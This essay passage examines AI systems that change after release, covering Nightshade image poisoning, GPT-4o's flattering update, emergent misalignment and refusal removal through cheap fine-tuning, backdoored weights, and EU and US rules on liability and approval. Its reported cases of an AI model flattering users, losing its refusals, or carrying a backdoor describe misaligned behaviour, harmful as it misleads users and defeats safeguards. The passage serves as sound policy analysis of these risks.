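Artists who object to AI companies using their work have also tried poisoning training data. Nightshade, a free tool released in January 2024 by a University of Chicago team, alters images in ways that people barely notice but that teach a model to connect them with the wrong word. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs might draw a cat when asked for a dog. People downloaded the tool about 250,000 times in the first five days. In the team's own experiments, fewer than a hundred altered images could spoil a model's response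 to one word.

Those downloads show how many people wanted to try the tool, but they aren't evidence that it damaged a commercial model. Developers can filter their images or go back to an older collection, and in 2025 another team published LightShed, a program that detects Nightshade's changes and largely removes them. The artists may still get some of what they want if filtering makes taking their work without permission more expensive.

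### Products that update from live use

Most of the products in this record learned in batches, between one version and the next. Some makers now release new versions far more often than others:

| Product | What changes | How often | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's GPT-4o | Weights | Five major updates in its first year | Test sets, safety tests, hands-on testing by experts, a trial with a few users |
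| Cursor's Composer | Weights | As often as every five hours | A test of each new version before release |
| Memory in ChatGPT and Claude | Stored notes | During or after conversations | Users can read and delete what it has saved |

GPT-4o's updates came about ten weeks apart on average, and Cursor can release almost five versions a day. OpenAI's expert testers spend significant time with each new model before release. Nobody could do that every five hours, so a company on Cursor's schedule has to depend mainly on automatic tests and measures of how users react.

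The GPT-4o case is worrying because the flattering model did well in both the automatic tests and the user trial, and the only warning came from people who had spent time talking to it. Programming tools are easier to check, because a test can show whether code runs without relying on whether the user was pleased. No test for flattery in a chatbot is as reliable.

Frequent updates can also limit harm, because a company that can release a new version in five hours can probably correct a bad one just as quickly, before as many people have used it. GPT-4o's flattery lasted about four days, partly because OpenAI needed a weekend to recognise it and another day to reverse it.

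Companies check memory the least, because they can test the program that writes the notes but not every set of notes it will write for hundreds of millions of people.

### What incident records miss

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists Tay as incident 6 and holds 28 reports on it. Journalists report on a chatbot that insults people on Twitter, but when a man retrains an image model at home, his case enters the record only if the police find his computer or he shares the results where an analyst is looking.

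Companies' retraining can be hard to notice too. OpenAI expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it proactively, and its release notes contained too little about what had changed. Users noticed because the model flattered them so heavily. If it had become slightly worse at advising people about their medicines, each user would have seen a few plausible answers and had nothing to compare them with. An outsider who suspects such a change can't inspect the weights of a closed model, and by the time someone investigates, the company may have replaced the version that gave the advice.

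Public reports of an incident, even a widely covered one, often lack the details needed to tell whether learning caused it. The dispute over Tay has lasted because the logs aren't public. The only detailed accounts of the GPT-4o and Grok incidents come from the companies responsible.

The records also leave out uses in which nothing went wrong. Spam filters have learned from users' reports for decades, and no database lists the messages they sorted correctly. As with robot accidents, a fair comparison requires knowing how much each kind of system was used. Suppose a list held 20 incidents with learning systems and 5 with fixed programs. If both had been used equally, the learning systems would have four times the incident rate of the fixed programs, but if they had been used ten times as much, their rate would be less than half as high.

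## What experts and regulators say about systems that change after approval

Accident records can't yet show whether learning makes a system more dangerous overall, and expert judgement is weak evidence on the question. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether a forecast was right, and after a few thousand forecasts everybody knows how far to trust them. Researchers have had almost no feedback of this kind on systems that learn in use, because so few exist.

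### Two surveys of researchers

In 2026 the team behind the essay series on language-model agents that learn surveyed AI safety researchers about continual learning. Ten replied, but one asked the team not to publish their answers, which left nine. Every question was optional, so some had only six or seven answers.

All the respondents expected continual learning to give attackers more openings for harmful retraining. They also all thought that clearer research on continual learning would be valuable and that the team's definition was at least passable. On the other 15 of the 18 numerical questions, their answers did not all fall on the same side of the midpoint. On each of the three forecasting questions, answers spanned 70 percentage points. Eight of nine expected learning agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected early, economy-changing agents to drift far from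 those goals as a result.

Agreement among all nine respondents is weak evidence of what safety researchers in general think. If 72% of the field held a view, nine researchers picked at random would still all hold it about 5% of the time (0.72⁹), so even a random sample would be compatible with more than a quarter of the field disagreeing. This sample wasn't random, the respondents had read the team's arguments before answering, and the team called the survey fairly low-effort. The point they agreed on also follows almost directly from what continual learning is.

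Soligo and colleagues report that experts in the other survey, which was preregistered, failed to predict emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow lesson. Before announcing that finding, Betley and colleagues showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

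The survey is a fair test of whether researchers in the field expected the effect, and they didn't. But rating surprise is easier than forecasting, and nobody had to give a probability. Experts were also surveyed about this result because it looked strange, so the survey can't show how often they are wrong about ordinary results. It is still a reason to distrust confident predictions about what a model will learn from new data, including reassuring ones.

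### Blame for what a machine has learned

If even specialists can't foresee what training will do, it may be unfair to blame a manufacturer for failing to. The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) made this argument in *The Responsibility Gap*. He held that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, meaning they knew what was happening and could have acted differently. The maker of the fixed-program warehouse robot wrote the rule about stopping distance and could have written a better one. But suppose a robot that learns at work breaks someone's leg because of a habit it picked up in its sixth month. Neither its maker nor the warehouse operator chose that habit, and the operator can't find it by reading the weights, so nobody had enough control to deserve blame. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept a gap that its traditional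 ideas of responsibility could not close.

One reply is that the maker had control earlier. A drunk driver can't steer properly at the time of the crash but is to blame for having started the car. Likewise, a maker that sells a learning robot knows that its behaviour may change, and can limit what it learns, monitor it, or keep it off the market. This reply accounts well for harm caused by carelessness, but not for harm that occurs even though everyone took reasonable care. Such harm also occurs with bridges and boilers, and people call it an accident. Learning creates a new problem only if it makes these accidents much more common.

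Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that holding someone responsible involves more than deciding whom to blame. People can also demand an explanation, or insist that somebody fix the fault, and these demands still make sense when nobody foresaw the harm. The law can also make a seller compensate an injured person even if the seller was not at fault, though this leaves the question of blame unanswered. These replies don't refute Matthias's argument as a claim about blame, but they make it much weaker as a claim that nobody can be made to answer for the harm.

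Responsibility is mostly clear when someone deliberately retrains a robot to cause harm. Someone who trains a robot to drive at people knows what it will do and chose to make it do so, using its learning as the means. It is less clear how much blame the retrainer deserves for harmful behaviour they didn't teach. A saboteur who teaches a model to write insecure code may not expect it to advise a stranger to hire a killer. That would have been a decent excuse before 2025, but the effect is now well known, so published research can expand what a retrainer ought to have foreseen.

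Blame is harder to assign when retraining weakens a system's refusals by accident. The pest-control firm that retrained a chatbot on harmless data did not mean to have this effect. At most it was careless, for instance if it never tested the result. The original developer may deserve some blame too, if it published the model's weights knowing that anyone could remove the refusals for a few dollars.

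### Approval for systems that continue to learn

Lawmakers have to decide how much a product can change before its approval lapses, even if philosophers haven't agreed. This is the practical question raised by the argument that test results become outdated when a system changes.

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Its definition of an AI system, quoted in SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so a system can qualify whether or not it keeps learning. The definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so such a program could fall outside the Act even if it ranked applicants unfairly.

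The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that sells it, must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment under the European Commission's text of *Article 43*. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a modification as substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.

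The Act makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after they go on sale. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial if they were "pre-determined by the provider" at the first assessment and described in the technical documents. The Act also requires providers of such systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the inputs for further learning, and to protect high-risk systems against data poisoning.

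How much protection this gives depends on how providers describe their future changes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses a retailer that uses a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also used the tool for promotions, fed it attendance records and had it analyse videos, that would probably be a substantial modification. It is less clear whether retraining the tool on the latest twelve months of applications would count, even though this might shift results between demographic groups. The same uncertainty applies to lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes neither the code nor the training data.

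A provider can avoid later assessments by describing a wide range of changes at the start. For most hiring tools, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outside body checks the description.

CERRE also describes a hospital where several approved systems feed into one another. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the level of monitoring afterwards. The maker of the first system retrains it on newer data, within its declared plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The second system may then perform worse, because its makers tested it with the old estimates. The combination has changed even though nobody has substantially modified either system.

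None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union moved the starting date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were late. By October 2026 only one of the standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. A type of system already on sale before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. The amendment does not specify whether changes a system makes by learning could count as a significant change to its design.

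### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

The warehouse robot comes instead under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, as RISE's *Webinar* notes. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), as it is formally known, has special requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". The manufacturer must assess hazards from the ways the behaviour can be expected to evolve. The control system must not make the machine act "beyond its defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. If a self-evolving component performs a safety function, an outside body must examine it before sale.

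These requirements suit the robot that keeps learning. They are harder to apply to the frozen robot, because its behaviour evolved during training but has not changed since. Lawyers could argue over whether it counts as self-evolving. A manufacturer can also avoid the outside examination by keeping learning out of the safety functions. The learned model can steer without being a safety component if a separate scanner with a fixed program cuts power to the motors, which is roughly the design that protects people best.

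Until July 2026, AI in machinery was also due to come under the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The amendment took it out of that regime, and the European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The website page *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, agrees that this is the intention but points out that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

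Ståhl and Romani (2026) are more critical in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes and keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The detailed AI requirements will arrive late, as they say, but the Machinery Regulation's own rules start before then, in January 2027, and include keeping data on the decisions of software-based safety systems.

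### Retraining a general-purpose model

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who fine-tunes such a model takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training.

Very few retrainers will come near that threshold. The computing needed to train a given model grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens it reads, so if the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion. A hundred harmful examples of 500 tokens each, read ten times over, come to 500,000 tokens, or a ten-millionth of the threshold. The retraining experiments showed that this can be enough to remove nearly all of a model's refusals.

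Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, makes a similar objection, saying it has seen institutions materially change an open model's capabilities with fairly small datasets. The threshold is sensibly meant to spare thousands of small firms the paperwork of a model developer, but it measures effort, which is a poor guide to danger. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a firm below the threshold can still have duties for the product it builds. These duties depend on what the product is for, and hardly at all on the amount of retraining.

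A new rule in the Act addresses harmful retraining more directly. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems meant for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Anyone who puts an image model retrained for this purpose on the market breaks the ban. The original developer breaks it only if the model lacked reasonable safeguards and would foreseeably produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that a developer's duty to correct reported misuse should take account of how it released the system, including open-source releases. The original developer's liability will depend largely on whether regulators count the small add-on files that offenders train as a significant modification.

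### Changes approved in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of the European exception for planned changes. Under a 2022 law, medical device makers can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their applications. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI, issued in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

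For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. Its protocol would state which scans the company will use, how it will keep test scans separate from training scans, and how accurate the new version must be before release. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company doesn't need a new application to release a version that follows the protocol and meets the accuracy requirement. A change outside the plan, such as using the software to diagnose a different disease, may need a new application.

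A plan can cover changes that the software makes automatically, so the software can still learn while in use. But the company has to know beforehand what sort of change to expect and how to test for it. That is feasible for a tumour detector, whose results can be checked against right answers. It would be much harder for a general chatbot, which may change in an important way that nobody listed in the plan.

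### Who pays when a product learns to do harm

When approval rules fail to prevent harm, liability law decides who pays. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software and AI systems as products, so a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not at fault. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after sale.

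That comes close to rejecting Matthias's gap for compensation. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the manufacturer is also liable for faulty updates and for failing to supply security updates, as long as it still controls the software. In some countries, a manufacturer may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence will be difficult to use for a lost safety habit because research on retraining is now so widely published.

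The directive may take effect at different times in different countries, because each has to pass its own law. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament. A directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties, so an injured Austrian might have to rely on the old law for a while.

### A firm retrains an open model

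Suppose a European firm downloads an open-weight model that makes robots slow down near people. It fine-tunes the model on recordings of drivers who were paid by the box, and in March 2027 it starts selling warehouse robots under its own name. The robots are fast but no longer slow down much near people, and one of them breaks a worker's leg.

The AI Act has little effect in this case. The firm retrained the model with far less than a third of the computing used to train the original, so it has no duties as a model developer. The original developer is responsible for its own model but not for the retrained weights. The high-risk rules don't apply directly either, because that part of the Act no longer covers machinery.

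Under the Machinery Regulation, the firm is the manufacturer. It should have assessed the danger of collisions and designed the robots to avoid them, whatever model it started with. Authorities can order it to fix the robots or take them off the market.

Under the liability directive, the firm must compensate the worker if the robot was defective and the defect caused the injury. The worker doesn't have to prove that the firm was careless. If the technology makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the worker can show that a defect is likely, and the court can then presume it. The firm can't avoid liability by arguing that the robot learned the habit from its drivers.

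The original developer has good defences. The directive excludes the weights if the developer released them outside any commercial activity. If it released them commercially, it could be liable as the maker of a defective component, but it could point out that the component slowed down for people until the firm retrained it.

Small changes to the facts can shift the answer:

| What is different | Who answers |
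|---|---|
| The warehouse retrains a robot it bought | Possibly the warehouse, which can become the manufacturer if its change is substantial and creates a new danger |
| The robot picks up the habit at work, through learning the firm built in | The firm, because it designed a robot that could change in this way |
| The downloaded weights already contained a backdoor | The firm, and perhaps the supplier of the weights if it acted commercially |
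| The firm uses an open model to rank job applicants | The firm, as provider of a high-risk system, once those rules apply in December 2027 |
| The product is a medical device sold in the United States | The device's maker, which would need FDA authorisation for the device and for later changes outside an approved plan |

In the hiring case, the European Commission's *Article 25* makes the firm the provider because it has put a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The supplier of the original system must then help, for instance by disclosing "known limitations and failure modes", unless it clearly specified beforehand that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is easy for a supplier to get, and it could leave a small firm to assess a system it doesn't understand.

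An applicant whom the retrained model unfairly rejected would get nothing under the liability directive, which covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost job or lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. People with these losses have to rely on national law, where they often need to show that someone was at fault, and so face the problem Matthias described.

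The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, amid renewed calls for such a law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that Parliament is divided over bringing the rules back.

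Even under a law that is generous to victims, a victim needs somebody to sue. If an anonymous person retrains an open model, posts it online and disappears, that person is clearly to blame, but the victim may never find out who it was.
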